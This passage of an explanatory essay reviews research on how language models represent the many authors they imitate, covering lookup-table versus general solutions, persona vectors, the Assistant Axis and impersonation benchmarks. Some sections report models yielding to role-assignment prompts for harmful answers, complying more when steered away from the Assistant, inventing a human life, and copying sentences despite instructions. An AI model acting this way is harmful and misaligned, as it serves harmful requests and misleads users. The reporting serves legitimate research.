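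Authors probably follow a similar pattern, with a few prolific groups and a very long tail of rare ones. If the corpus contains one essay by a maker of bobbin lace, there is no way to predict from it whether lace-makers will turn up again, and storing something from the essay could be useful if they do. Feldman's theory, though, concerns labels that can't be worked out from the rest of the data. Most of what a lace-maker writes is predictable from other people's English, other crafts and other essays, so the argument supports storing her unusual terms and opinions but not a complete routine for her. A model that fits any of the other four accounts could also store those terms and opinions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, calls it unclear whether such results apply to more typical datasets.

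Storing rare cases may even help a model to go beyond blends. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine features it has memorised from different rare examples. A model that had memorised a lace-maker's vocabulary and a Trotskyist's opinions might be able to imitate a Trotskyist lace-maker. But its entries would represent parts of people, whereas each entry in the lookup-table account represents a whole person or group.

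### Experiments with few and many sources

A network does not necessarily learn a lookup table, even when one would fit in memory. To test whether it does, experimenters have trained small transformers on data from a known number of hidden sources and compared the results with an exact lookup table.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used linear regression, the problem of fitting a straight-line relationship to data. Each source, which they call a task, is a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. To produce an example, a task takes eight random inputs **x**, multiplies each by the matching number in its list, adds up the results and adds a little noise ε:

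y = **w**·**x** + ε

The transformer reads up to 16 examples from one task and predicts each y from the examples before it. The examples carry no task label, so the network must infer what sort of source produced them, much as a language model must infer what sort of author wrote a text. Raventós and colleagues drew the tasks at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution before training and varied the number of tasks.

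Two ideal predictors are possible here. The memorising predictor is a lookup table in the strict sense. It keeps a list of the training tasks, weights each by how well it fits the examples so far, and averages:

**ŵ** = Σᵢ pᵢ**w**ᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − **w**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here **w**ᵢ is a stored task, the inner sum runs over the examples seen so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The formula is the mixture of authors from the previous section, applied to regression tasks. The general predictor uses ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate the eight numbers directly from the examples, without a list of stored tasks. Ridge regression shrinks the estimates slightly towards zero. The memorising predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, while the general one is best on new tasks from the same Gaussian distribution.

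With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's loss closely matched that of the memorising predictor. It did very well on tasks from training and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, it began to outperform that predictor on new tasks, and by 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks it was about as good as ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues then gave the network more examples of each task without adding any tasks. When the number of tasks was below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵, the extra data made the network more like the lookup table. Above the threshold, it made the network more like ridge regression, even though the lookup table would have given a lower training loss.

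They also tested blends by creating new tasks that lay between two training tasks. A network trained on 32 tasks did no better on these than the lookup table, and it did worst near the midpoint, where the new tasks were far from both originals. A network trained on 1,024 tasks did better than the table but worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression. So the lookup-table prediction about unfamiliar sources holds only for networks that have seen few sources.

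Raventós and colleagues tested whether the larger networks still had a table, but a blurred one. They gave the memorising predictor a fuzzy cloud around each task instead of a point, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still beat it. A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, suggests that lack of storage space isn't the explanation either. The 32,768 tasks come to about 262,000 numbers. A transformer of the size they used has around 1.6 million parameters, which at 3.6 bits each gives more than 20 bits for every number. Training also showed the network nearly 4,000 sequences from each task. The network could probably have stored all the tasks, at least roughly, but that would be useful only if it could also find the right one.

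The threshold depended on the network and the problem. For a smaller transformer, it was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, lowered it. When Raventós and colleagues lengthened each task from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, the threshold rose from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶. This increase is modest, given that the range of possible tasks, and the number of entries a lookup table would need to cover it, grow exponentially with the length of each task.

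### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, set out to explain why a network would learn the general solution when a lookup table predicts its training data better. They trained transformers on the regression above, a classification task, and a task in which each source is an urn of coloured balls and the network estimates the proportions from a series of draws. In all three, the networks behaved like a memorising predictor, a general one, or a weighted average of the two.

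Their explanation is that a network's preference depends on how well a solution fits the data and on how complicated it is. After N steps of training on D tasks, the log odds in favour of the memorising predictor are

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and the last term is a penalty for its greater complexity. The memorising predictor has to include the list of tasks, so its complexity grows with D. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each predictor with ordinary compression software. They fitted the constants α, β and γ to the trained networks' behaviour.

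Early in training, N is small and the penalty outweighs the first term, so the network tends towards the simple general solution. As evidence builds up, the first term can overtake the penalty, and the network starts memorising. With few tasks, this happens almost at once. With an intermediate number, the network handles new tasks well at first but later loses that ability. With many tasks, training may end before the switch happens.

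With only those three constants, the formula predicted the networks' outputs closely. Averaged over many combinations of network width, context length and task size, it explained 97% of the variation in regression (R² = 0.97), had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the networks on the urns, and agreed with them on 92% of classifications. It also captured the effect of size, in that wider networks had a smaller penalty for complexity and memorised more. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks, in settings where two predictors explain nearly everything, and that compressed file size is a crude measure of what is complex for a transformer.

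Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about very long training. Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, more training only brings the network closer to the general solution, and that training the small network four times longer didn't move the threshold. But in the urn experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. Under their formula, the switch to memorising can take practically forever once the two predictors give nearly the same answers, so the disagreement may matter little for a model trained on millions of authors.

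Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found both patterns, depending on the number of sources. Their sources were Markov chains, simple random processes in which the next of ten symbols depends only on the current one. When the number of chains was below a lower threshold, a two-layer transformer went on to memorise them. Between that threshold and an upper one, it learned the general solution, then lost it as it memorised the chains. Above the upper threshold, it appeared to keep the general solution indefinitely. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between circuits that form at different speeds, and the upper one to the network's inability to encode and retrieve so many chains.

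The two solutions may also be less distinct than this suggests. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes transformers that eventually combined stored answers with information from the prompt. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that in regression the general solution is an unfinished version of the memorising one. They studied kernel machines, simpler learners whose mathematics is better understood. As the amount of data grew, these machines first learned the average of the training tasks, then something close to ridge regression, and finally the finer details that pull each prediction towards the nearest stored task.

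Those details depend on how the training tasks differ from a Gaussian distribution. When Turnbull and Simon removed many of these differences without changing the number of tasks, ordinary transformers took much longer to memorise. They conclude that generalisation depends on how Gaussian the tasks are, not on how many there are.

### From regression tasks to people

In these experiments, as in imitating an author, a hidden source produced each sequence and the network has to infer the source from the sequence. The results therefore give reason to doubt that a model trained on millions of people would work as a pure lookup table. Transformers can switch from the table to a general solution once the training data comes from a few tens of thousands of sources, even when the table would predict that data better. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) adds a theoretical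 result, supported by experiments on transformers like GPT-2, that varied training tasks can let a network handle new ones that had no chance of appearing in training. Imitating the Zen Buddhist Trump supporter would be a new task of this sort.

The thresholds from these experiments don't carry over to language models. Eight independent numbers define a regression task, but nobody knows how many numbers describe a person or how to count the separate sources in a web corpus. Raventós and colleagues also say it is unclear how to sort such a corpus into tasks. Large networks memorise more readily than small ones, and current language models are many thousands of times larger than the transformers in these experiments.

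People are also distributed differently from the regression tasks, which were all equally common and came from one smooth distribution. A corpus contains thousands of pages by or about some people and a single comment from most. The trade-off between loss and complexity suggests that a model would represent an author separately if doing so lowered the loss enough to justify the added complexity, and would use something general for everyone else. People also cluster into parties, professions and fandoms, and if Turnbull and Simon's finding extends to language, those clusters would make a model more likely to store groups. No one has tested either extension on authors.

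In the experiments, the general solution is ridge regression, a short formula that statisticians already knew. There is no equivalent formula for people. A general solution for authors could fit any of the other four accounts, so evidence against a lookup table doesn't favour any one of them.

Gibson and colleagues found that a memorising network need not be a literal table. The circuit their transformer used to recall stored chains pooled information from the whole sequence into an internal representation of the chain, which then adjusted the later layers. A simplified version of this circuit could also produce the general solution in some settings. The same kind of circuit could therefore act as a table when it has only a few sources to tell apart and as a continuous space when it has many.

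## A space of possible authors

In the latent-space account, the model represents authors as positions in a space rather than as separate entries in a lookup table. It estimates the author's position from the prompt, and that position sets the beliefs, knowledge and attitudes that shape the next words. Authors with nearby positions write alike, and the model can also write from positions that no author in the training text occupied.

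The position is "latent" because no document states it, so the model has to infer it. If **z** is the list of numbers that gives the position, the prediction is

P(next token | text so far) ≈ f(text so far, **z**)

where f is a single network that serves every author. A map can be far more economical than a table. Twenty independent directions with only two settings each can tell apart 2²⁰ kinds of author, or about a million, and every further direction doubles the number. The Zen Buddhist Trump supporter needs no entry of his own, as long as religion and politics have separate directions.

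*What kinds of algorithms do multi-human imitators learn?* combines two claims that could be true or false independently. The *location claim* is that the model represents the author as a point in a continuous space. The *partition claim* is that this point switches particular knowledge and abilities on or off, as in the example of the teenager's chemistry homework.

Evidence for the location claim doesn't support the partition claim, because the rival accounts are also compatible with a map of authors. On the constraint account, a position on the map could determine which limits apply. On the psychologist account, it could describe the character the model is playing. Suppose researchers find a direction in the activations that separates weak chemistry pupils from professional chemists, and that pushing the activations along it makes the model write wrong formulas. The push may have disabled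 the model's knowledge of the right formula, or it may have made the model imitate a weak pupil while that knowledge stayed active. To tell which happened, researchers would have to check whether the model still computes the right formula while it writes the wrong one.

### Early evidence

In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained an LSTM to predict Amazon reviews one character at a time. The training used no sentiment labels, but one of the network's 4,096 units, later known as the sentiment neuron, came to track whether a review was favourable. By fixing this unit's value, they could make the network write favourable or hostile reviews. A reviewer's opinion of a product is an author variable, so this was an early case of next-token training producing a simple internal number for one. However, the result covered only one variable in one genre, and that variable shows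 in almost every sentence of a review.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, took on a harder variable. A web corpus contains both public health agencies and conspiracy sites, without labels for which of them to believe, yet researchers can often read the truth of a statement off a model's activations. Joshi and colleagues proposed that the model learns this by grouping authors. They assume that text comes about in two steps:

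θ ~ p(θ | persona), then text ~ p(text | θ)

Here θ stands for one agent, a source of text with its own beliefs and style. A persona is a group of similar agents, which lie close together in the space of possible θ. No agent is right about everything, but if the mostly truthful ones share other features, such as a formal style, a model can identify the group and predict that its members will be truthful on topics where its training data contains none of their writing.

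Joshi and colleagues looked for a truthful persona in Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, using questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that invites popular misconceptions. A linear probe on the model's activations at the end of a question predicted whether the model's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 65%. The probe did no better than guessing when given only activations from the instruction that preceded every question. This is modest evidence for a truthful persona. Because the probe used only activations from before the answer, it may instead have detected questions that contain a false assumption, as Joshi and colleagues suggest.

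Fine-tuning had larger effects. Alpaca truthfully answered 39% of TruthfulQA questions before fine-tuning, 74% after training on truthful answers to unrelated questions, and 10% after training on false answers. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not produce a similar gain. But on a second set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while false training lowered it to 31%. Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may have improved partly by learning to disagree.

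An artificial experiment by Joshi and colleagues shows more clearly how such a space could generalise. They invented arithmetic operators, each with a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning (addition) and 1 under its false meaning (subtraction). Every equation began with the name of the agent who wrote it. In one corpus, some agents favoured the true meaning of every operator and others favoured the false one. In the other, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no truthful group. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on each corpus, leaving some agents' equations for one operator out of the training data.

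When the data included a truthful group, the network predicted that a truthful agent would be right about the missing operator and an untruthful agent would be wrong about it. Without such a group, it predicted false answers even from the most truthful of these agents, because the most similar agent with a full record was wrong about that operator. The network seems to have predicted an agent's answers from those of its nearest neighbours, which fits the location claim. The accuracy of these predictions depended on how the agents clustered. Each equation named its agent, so the network never had to infer the author from the writing, which is the harder part of the problem in real text.

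### Directions for traits and roles

Most recent work looks for directions in the activations, which are weighted combinations of many numbers, instead of single units. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, explains the recipe. It starts from nothing more than a description of a trait in ordinary language. Researchers collect responses in which the model shows the trait and responses in which it doesn't, then subtract one average from the other:

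**v** = (mean activations with the trait) − (mean activations without it)

Adding a multiple of **v** during generation strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. Researchers can also monitor a model by measuring how far its activations have moved in the direction of **v**. In a later project described in the book, researchers extracted ten such vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality dimension, and found that they could be combined by simple arithmetic. If the location claim is right, we would expect traits to add up like coordinates in this way.

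*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) credits Chen and colleagues with showing that post-training can also move a model's character along these directions, often in ways that the developers didn't expect. On the latent-space account, such training moves the model to a different point in a space of possible authors that it already represents. The shift alone doesn't favour that account over the others, since a change in the character that a psychologist plays could look the same.

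Lu and colleagues mapped whole roles instead of single traits. They used three post-trained models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and 275 roles, including gamer, consultant, ghost and hive. For every role, each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions to play it, giving 1,200 answers. Another language model filtered out answers that failed to play the role. Lu and colleagues then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a point for each role, with separate points for full and partial performances.

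They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The first direction was almost the same in all three models. It ran from characters such as the bard and the ghost to professional roles such as the evaluator and the consultant, and the default Assistant lay close to the professional end. The other directions differed more between models. In Qwen and Llama, the second direction ran from collective beings such as the swarm and the hive to individuals such as the teenager and the procrastinator. In Gemma, it ran from informal roles to systematic ones.

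Real authors may differ in more ways than these few directions capture. Averaging over up to 1,200 answers removes whatever varies from one answer to the next, and directions derived from a few hundred roles can't capture differences that the list of roles left out. When the models answered ordinary chat messages as the Assistant, the directions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in their activations. Much of the rest presumably reflects the content and wording of the answers, but some of it could distinguish authors more finely than roles like "bard" and "consultant" do.

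Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average activations of the default Assistant minus the average over all fully played roles. They steered models along this axis while assigning them roles that they usually play only superficially. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that it was a language model developed in China. With moderate steering away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering toward the Assistant made the models more resistant to prompts that assign a role to get harmful answers, which worked between 65% and 89% of the time without steering.

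The five accounts concern what a model learns from predicting many people's text, so evidence from base models matters more than evidence from assistants. Lu and colleagues fed role-playing answers from post-trained Gemma into the base version and found nearly the same principal directions in both. This shows that the base model already distinguishes such characters when it reads them, although the post-trained model wrote the text. They also steered two base models along the axis as the models completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the models write more often as therapists and consultants, and less often as people with a spiritual or religious purpose. The axis therefore affects which sort of person a base model writes as, before post-training has created an Assistant.

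A model's position on the axis can change quickly. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the Assistant when helping with code or writing, and drifted away when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own awareness. The latest user message predicted much of where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but little of how far it would move from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). If the position were an estimate of one stable author, it should depend more on the earlier conversation. The axis may partly reflect the kind of reply a message calls for, since any author would use different language to comfort someone than to list test cases.

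### From a direction to a mechanism

A probe can read a property that the model makes little use of. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, give an example. They studied encoders, which turn a passage into numbers but don't generate text, after further training to judge whether two scholarly passages share their authors. The encoders all began as the same network, had the same training data and loss, and differed only in how they compared passages. One that averaged its activations over the whole passage before comparing placed 12% of the matching passages among its top 20 results. Another that compared passages token by token placed 49% in its top 20.

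Linear probes couldn't explain this fourfold gap. They recovered habits such as word length, capitalisation and punctuation equally well from both encoders, at the same layers, and also from an encoder with no training in authorship. The difference appeared only when Kulumba and colleagues swapped activations between passages, one layer at a time, to find where the information needed for a correct match came together. This happened by about layer 10 of 23 in the averaging encoder and by about layer 16 in the token-by-token encoder. The swaps used only 148 sets of three passages, and the encoders judge authorship instead of imitating authors. But the result is a reason for caution about author variables found in language models, because a probe can succeed whether or not the model uses the variable.

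Steering is better evidence because it changes behaviour, but it shows only the effects of the direction researchers tried. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages, so it combines everything that separates the Assistant from several hundred characters, including tone, subject and whether the speaker admits to being an AI. Steering away from the Assistant also affected models differently. Qwen tended to invent a human life for itself, Gemma more often took on non-human identities, and Llama did both about equally often. Stronger steering produced mystical or theatrical prose, which may reflect how a network behaves outside its usual range more than how it represents mystics.

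One coordinate doesn't determine what a character will do, either. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a role in one turn and gave it a harmful request in the next. Qwen complied more often the further the role had moved it from the Assistant, but the correlation was moderate (between 0.39 and 0.52). The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon complied more often. The difference between those two characters therefore lies in some other direction, or isn't a direction at all.

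Principal component analysis can find a few smooth axes among a model's authors even if the model stores them as separate types. If a model stores three types, for example, their average activations must lie in a plane, so two axes will describe them perfectly even if the model can't write as anyone in between. To test whether the space is continuous, researchers could move the activations gradually from one author to another and check whether the writing changes gradually or jumps. Lu and colleagues reported how often steered replies fell into a few categories, such as human or mystical. A gradual rise in those rates fits both a smooth change in the writing and a growing chance of a sudden switch.

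*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* offers some evidence of clusters. Llama 3.1 70B wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters. It then judged, as each character and as the plain Assistant, whether it had written a given summary. The Assistant claimed 89% of the librarian's summaries as its own and 5% of the pirate's. Across all 22 characters, the further a character's activations lay from the Assistant's, the less often the Assistant claimed that character's text (a correlation of −0.88). So distance on the map predicts behaviour, as long as it is measured from the Assistant.

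Between other pairs of characters, distance predicted much less, with an average correlation of only −0.26. One group of characters, including the librarian, the professor and the robot, readily claimed each other's summaries. A second group included the poet, the pirate and the dragon, and characters almost never claimed summaries from the other group. Within the second group, claims were often uneven. The pirate claimed 97% of the dragon's summaries, but the dragon claimed only 30% of the pirate's. Distance alone can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

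A different quantity explained the second group better: how much more predictable a summary was to the model in character than to the model as the Assistant. The study tried 22 other characters as the baseline in place of the Assistant, and none worked as consistently well. This suggests that the model represents characters mainly by how they differ from the Assistant, which would put the Assistant at the centre of the space. However, the evidence is correlational, and the two groups appear in the model's answers, which may not match clusters in its activations. The Assistant's central position is also probably a product of post-training, since a base model has no default Assistant.

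### How closely a model can match one person

If the model can place an author at any point in a fine-grained space, a few samples of someone's writing should let it imitate that individual, and not only a type such as a pirate or a consultant. Two studies from 2026 tested this with real people and found that models had little success.

In *PERSONALBENCH*, Sawant (2026) had Qwen 3 32B write new posts on topics that 50 bloggers had covered between 1999 and 2004. The model worked from a neutral summary of each topic, because prompts that quoted the original post gave away the author's voice. In one condition, it had no information about the author. In the others, it had five sample posts, a written profile of the author's style, or samples together with stylistic measurements and examples of other bloggers' writing to avoid imitating. Sawant scored the results with LUAR, a network trained to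 recognise whether texts share an author.

| Texts compared | Average LUAR similarity |
|---|---|
| Posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |
| Posts by two different bloggers | 0.626 |
| The target's posts and imitations based on five samples | 0.508 |
| The target's posts and generated posts with no author information | 0.484 |
| Generated posts aimed at two different bloggers | 0.858 |

The imitations resembled their targets less than two random bloggers resembled each other. Information about the author still had some effect, since the imitations were slightly closer to their own target than to a wrong one (0.497 against 0.459). LUAR also identified fairly reliably which generated posts had the same target when it compared those posts only with each other. Subject matter may partly explain this, because the topics for each target came from that blogger's own posts.

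*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* used stronger models and 100 Amazon reviewers, and also measured style with LUAR, but as a distance. The average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between two by different people. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations averaged 0.300 and Claude Opus 4.5's 0.377, while the other four models averaged between 0.45 and 0.53, depending on the prompt. Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Its imitations repeated about 700 sentences from the samples exactly, even when it was told not to, whereas the reviewers' own texts shared only 58 sentences across different reviews. Copying someone's sentences requires no model of the writer, so Gemini's success rate of 29% to 36% is weaker evidence that it had one. These tests ended in January 2026, and newer models may do better.

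One possible reason for these failures is that the space is coarse, so the model can find the right type of person but not the individual. Coarseness alone would not produce Sawant's scores. A model that missed only a blogger's finer details would write like a similar blogger, so its posts should score at least as high as a random blogger's, but they scored well below that. If a coarse space had room only for common types, unusual writers should also be harder to imitate. In the reviewer study, however, how far a reviewer's style lay from everyone else's made no reliable difference to any of the six models. Five of the six did better with reviewers who wrote consistently from one review to the next. Neither finding rules out a coarse space, because most of the imitations were so far from their targets that a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed.

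A house style from post-training explains more of the pattern. Posts generated to imitate two different bloggers were far more alike than any two bloggers' own posts, and even more alike than two sets of posts by one blogger. Sawant repeated the test on a smaller scale with a second model, GLM-4 32B, and each model's posts were more like its own other posts than like the other model's. In the reviewer study, a simple classifier that counted words and word pairs told the six models and the humans apart with 87% accuracy. These results fit Lu and colleagues' finding that post-trained models keep the Assistant's identity when playing roles similar to it. But both benchmarks tested assistants, and without the base versions of the same models writing as the same people, nobody can say how much of the house style comes from post-training and how much from next-token training.

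Weak prompting is the third candidate, though more elaborate prompts helped very little. Sawant's four conditions differed by only 0.024. In the reviewer study, detailed instructions slightly improved four of the six models, made almost no difference to GPT 5.2, and made Grok 4.1 Fast clearly worse. But the task itself may have widened the gap. Sawant asked for a blog post of two or three paragraphs about a summarised topic, while one of the original posts was mostly a list of links to old entries. A model that followed this instruction would have missed the blogger's usual format even if it represented her well. Sawant acknowledges that the difference in format may inflate the distance between real and generated posts.

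The house style makes these results weaker evidence about the latent-space account. A model might estimate an author's position precisely from five posts and still be unable to write in that author's style, because post-training pulls its output back towards the Assistant's. Researchers could test this by checking how well the model's activations identify the blogger while it reads the samples, and whether they still do once it begins to write.

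### Whether the position limits ability

None of the evidence so far bears directly on the partition claim. Truthfulness, sarcasm and being a ghost are matters of belief, tone or identity, and a model could change all of them while keeping all its abilities.

Joshi and colleagues came closest to testing the partition claim, in an arithmetic experiment. They trained two linear probes on the network's last layer, one to read the true answer to an equation and the other the false answer, just before the network produced either. They used agents and an operator that had never appeared together in training. Whether or not the agent was truthful, the first probe was right at least 92% of the time and the second at least 79%. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation did much worse, at under 50% and about 25%. Joshi and colleagues concluded that the network computes both answers and then picks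 the one that suits the agent. If the partition claim were right, an untruthful agent's position should have kept the network from computing the true answer.

However, the corpus made this outcome likely because no agent in it was completely truthful or untruthful. If an agent gives the true answer one time in ten, a good predictor must give that answer a probability of about 10%, which requires computing the answer. Even a network that switched off all useless knowledge would therefore have kept both the true and the false answer. A better test would include agents who are never right about an operator.

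The same reasoning applies to real authors, and it makes a strict version of the partition claim less plausible. Pupils who are bad at chemistry still get some formulas right, and the text rarely makes it certain that the writer is a bad pupil. The ideal mixture therefore gives some weight to the right formula in most contexts where the question comes up. A model can switch an ability off without making its predictions worse only where no plausible author would use it, such as organic chemistry in a story by a five-year-old. Even there, switching it off would not save time, because an ordinary transformer does the same amount of computation for every token, though it might free some room in the activations.

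Lu and colleagues measured models' abilities while keeping their activations from falling below a minimum on the Assistant Axis, at several layers at once. This cut harmful responses to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. But the minimum was roughly the Assistant's average, so the intervention kept the models in their normal range. The experiment doesn't show how well they would do mathematics elsewhere in the space.

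Lu and colleagues' list of roles already includes a fool, an amateur and a mathematician, which could be used for such an experiment. Researchers could steer a base model towards the fool, give it problems it can normally solve, and probe its activations for the right answer while it writes a wrong one. If the probe found the right answer, they could test whether the model was using it by altering it in the activations and seeing whether the text changed. If the partition claim is correct, the right answer should be missing from the activations as well as the text.

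## One shared ability with learned limits for each author

Under the constraint account, a language model learns a single idealised model of reasoning, writing and recall, and memorises limits for particular groups and contexts. These limits cover people's biases, their mental limitations and the subjects they know nothing about. Van Merwijk proposed this as the simplest way to represent text by many people if the network and its training data were infinitely large. Real models are finite, so they might fit the account only in part.

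### A simple rule and a table of exceptions

Van Merwijk's analogy came from a hypothesis about overparameterised networks, which have more parameters than they need to fit their training data. If such a network is trained to tell cats from dogs and 5% of its training photographs are mislabelled, it can learn to reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, and still do well on new photographs. According to the hypothesis, the network stores a simple rule along with a table of the mislabelled exceptions. In the constraint account, the idealised thinker corresponds to the rule and human failings correspond to the exceptions.

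The hypothesis is meant to explain *double descent*. As networks get larger, their error on new data often falls, rises around the size at which they can only just fit every training example, and then falls again. A commenter on Van Merwijk's post objected that a network at the first minimum should have learned the simple rule without the exceptions. The commenter asked why, if the analogy holds, that network isn't more intelligent than the larger ones with lower loss.

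One possible answer is that an idealised model of all human reasoning wouldn't fit in the smaller network either. But the objection does reveal a weakness in the analogy. The rule for the photographs predicts well on its own because most labels are right and the wrong ones are random. An idealised thinker would predict people badly, since many of them make the same spelling mistakes and believe the same myths. Training would reward a small network for learning those common habits first. Where most writers are wrong about something, the network would learn the mistake as the simple rule and the experts' views as exceptions.

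Simplicity also gives no reason to expect a model to record the skills authors lack rather than the skills they have. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 groups of authors and 100 skills. A model can save a lot of space by storing each skill once and recording which groups have it, which takes at most 100,000 yes-or-no entries. Recording which groups lack it would take the same space. The choice matters for an author who belongs to none of the groups, because that author would get every skill if the model records what people lack and none if it records what they have.

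Van Merwijk predicts that the full ability might appear far out of distribution. This prediction therefore depends on the model recording what people lack. He also predicts that fine-tuning might release the ability quickly in specific contexts, which requires only that the authors share their skills.

### Whether one prompt can reach everything

In a comment on the post, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that some modest version of the account has to be true, at least for factual knowledge and programming. A large model has memorised more of Wikipedia than any person and has learned more programming languages, although a human programmer may know a few of them better. Imitating one person limits the model's output, but the rest of the knowledge is still in its parameters. Anyone who says that the model can never use all of it must claim that no prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning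 could bring it out, and that the model can only ever use portions that match what some human knows. Gwern thought that this claim would need strong evidence, and that only measurement could show how far the pooled ability goes.

Van Merwijk replied that the claim is less remarkable if it concerns single prompts. Many prompts together might draw out everything the model knows, even if no one prompt could. For example, there might be some knowledge the model can use only when the text sounds like an American gun rights activist. Over a thousand conversations, such a model would know more than any person, but perhaps no more than a person in any one of them. Such a model would fit the latent-space account better than Van Merwijk's own, because its knowledge would depend on where it placed the author. His reply also leaves out further training, which Gwern's argument covered as well as prompts.

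*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* imagines a model that has found a pattern in astronomical records that no astronomer knows. Asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model would answer as an astronomer would, without using the pattern. But it might use the pattern to complete a report that began "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". The essay also cites a real test in which GPT-3 answered questions fairly well in Catalan, which made up only 0.02% of its training text. The essay infers that the model could give answers in Catalan that no Catalan speaker knows. If so, the model can use knowledge learned from one group of writers when it imitates another.

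In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can combine what different authors know. They took a network of real facts, replaced the names with fictional ones, divided it into 5,000 clusters and gave each simulated expert one cluster. They then trained the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on six million paragraphs by these experts. The training text also included 80,000 sentences that each combined two facts known to the same expert. The test questions required one fact from each of two experts. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, and the model had to name the birthplace of the company's founder.

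The model recalled single facts almost perfectly. It correctly answered 34% of the questions that combined two experts' facts, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names and relations tend to appear together. When it wrote out the intermediate step (the founder's name), its accuracy rose above 60%. So the model had stored both facts but often could not combine them in a single step, which supports Gwern's view of storage and partly supports Van Merwijk's view of access. But the boundary between experts may not have caused the difficulty. Abreu and colleagues cite several studies in which language models struggled to combine facts they could recall separately, even though the facts were not divided between authors. The experts in this experiment also wrote nothing false, so the model had no human errors to imitate.

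### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

Chess allows a more exact test because ratings measure skill and a strong chess program can judge every move. For *Transcendence*, the Kempner Institute team trained transformers with 50 million parameters on the written moves of online games. It capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The models received no ratings or board positions. With ordinary sampling, they did not play above their caps. At a very low sampling temperature, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500.

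Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable choices. If p is the probability that the model gives to a move, then at temperature τ it plays the move with a probability proportional to

p^(1/τ)

At temperature 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts people would. As the temperature approaches zero, it always plays the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players it learned from.

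Suppose that 40% of weak players find the best move in a position. The table gives two invented cases. In one, the remaining 60% split equally among three blunders, and in the other, they all fall for the same trap.

| Temperature | Chance of the best move, with three different blunders | Chance of the best move, with one shared trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |

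At a low temperature, the model mostly plays the move that players choose most often. That is the best move when players make different mistakes, even if most of them miss it, but when they share a mistake the model does worse than the average player. The Kempner Institute team proved that at temperature 1 a perfect imitator can't beat the best player in its data if every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in each position. They also proved that lowering the temperature can help even when the data come from a single player who is usually right but sometimes moves at random.

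The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above that rating. The team suggests that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes them. In positions common enough to compare, players' moves became less varied as the rating cap rose.

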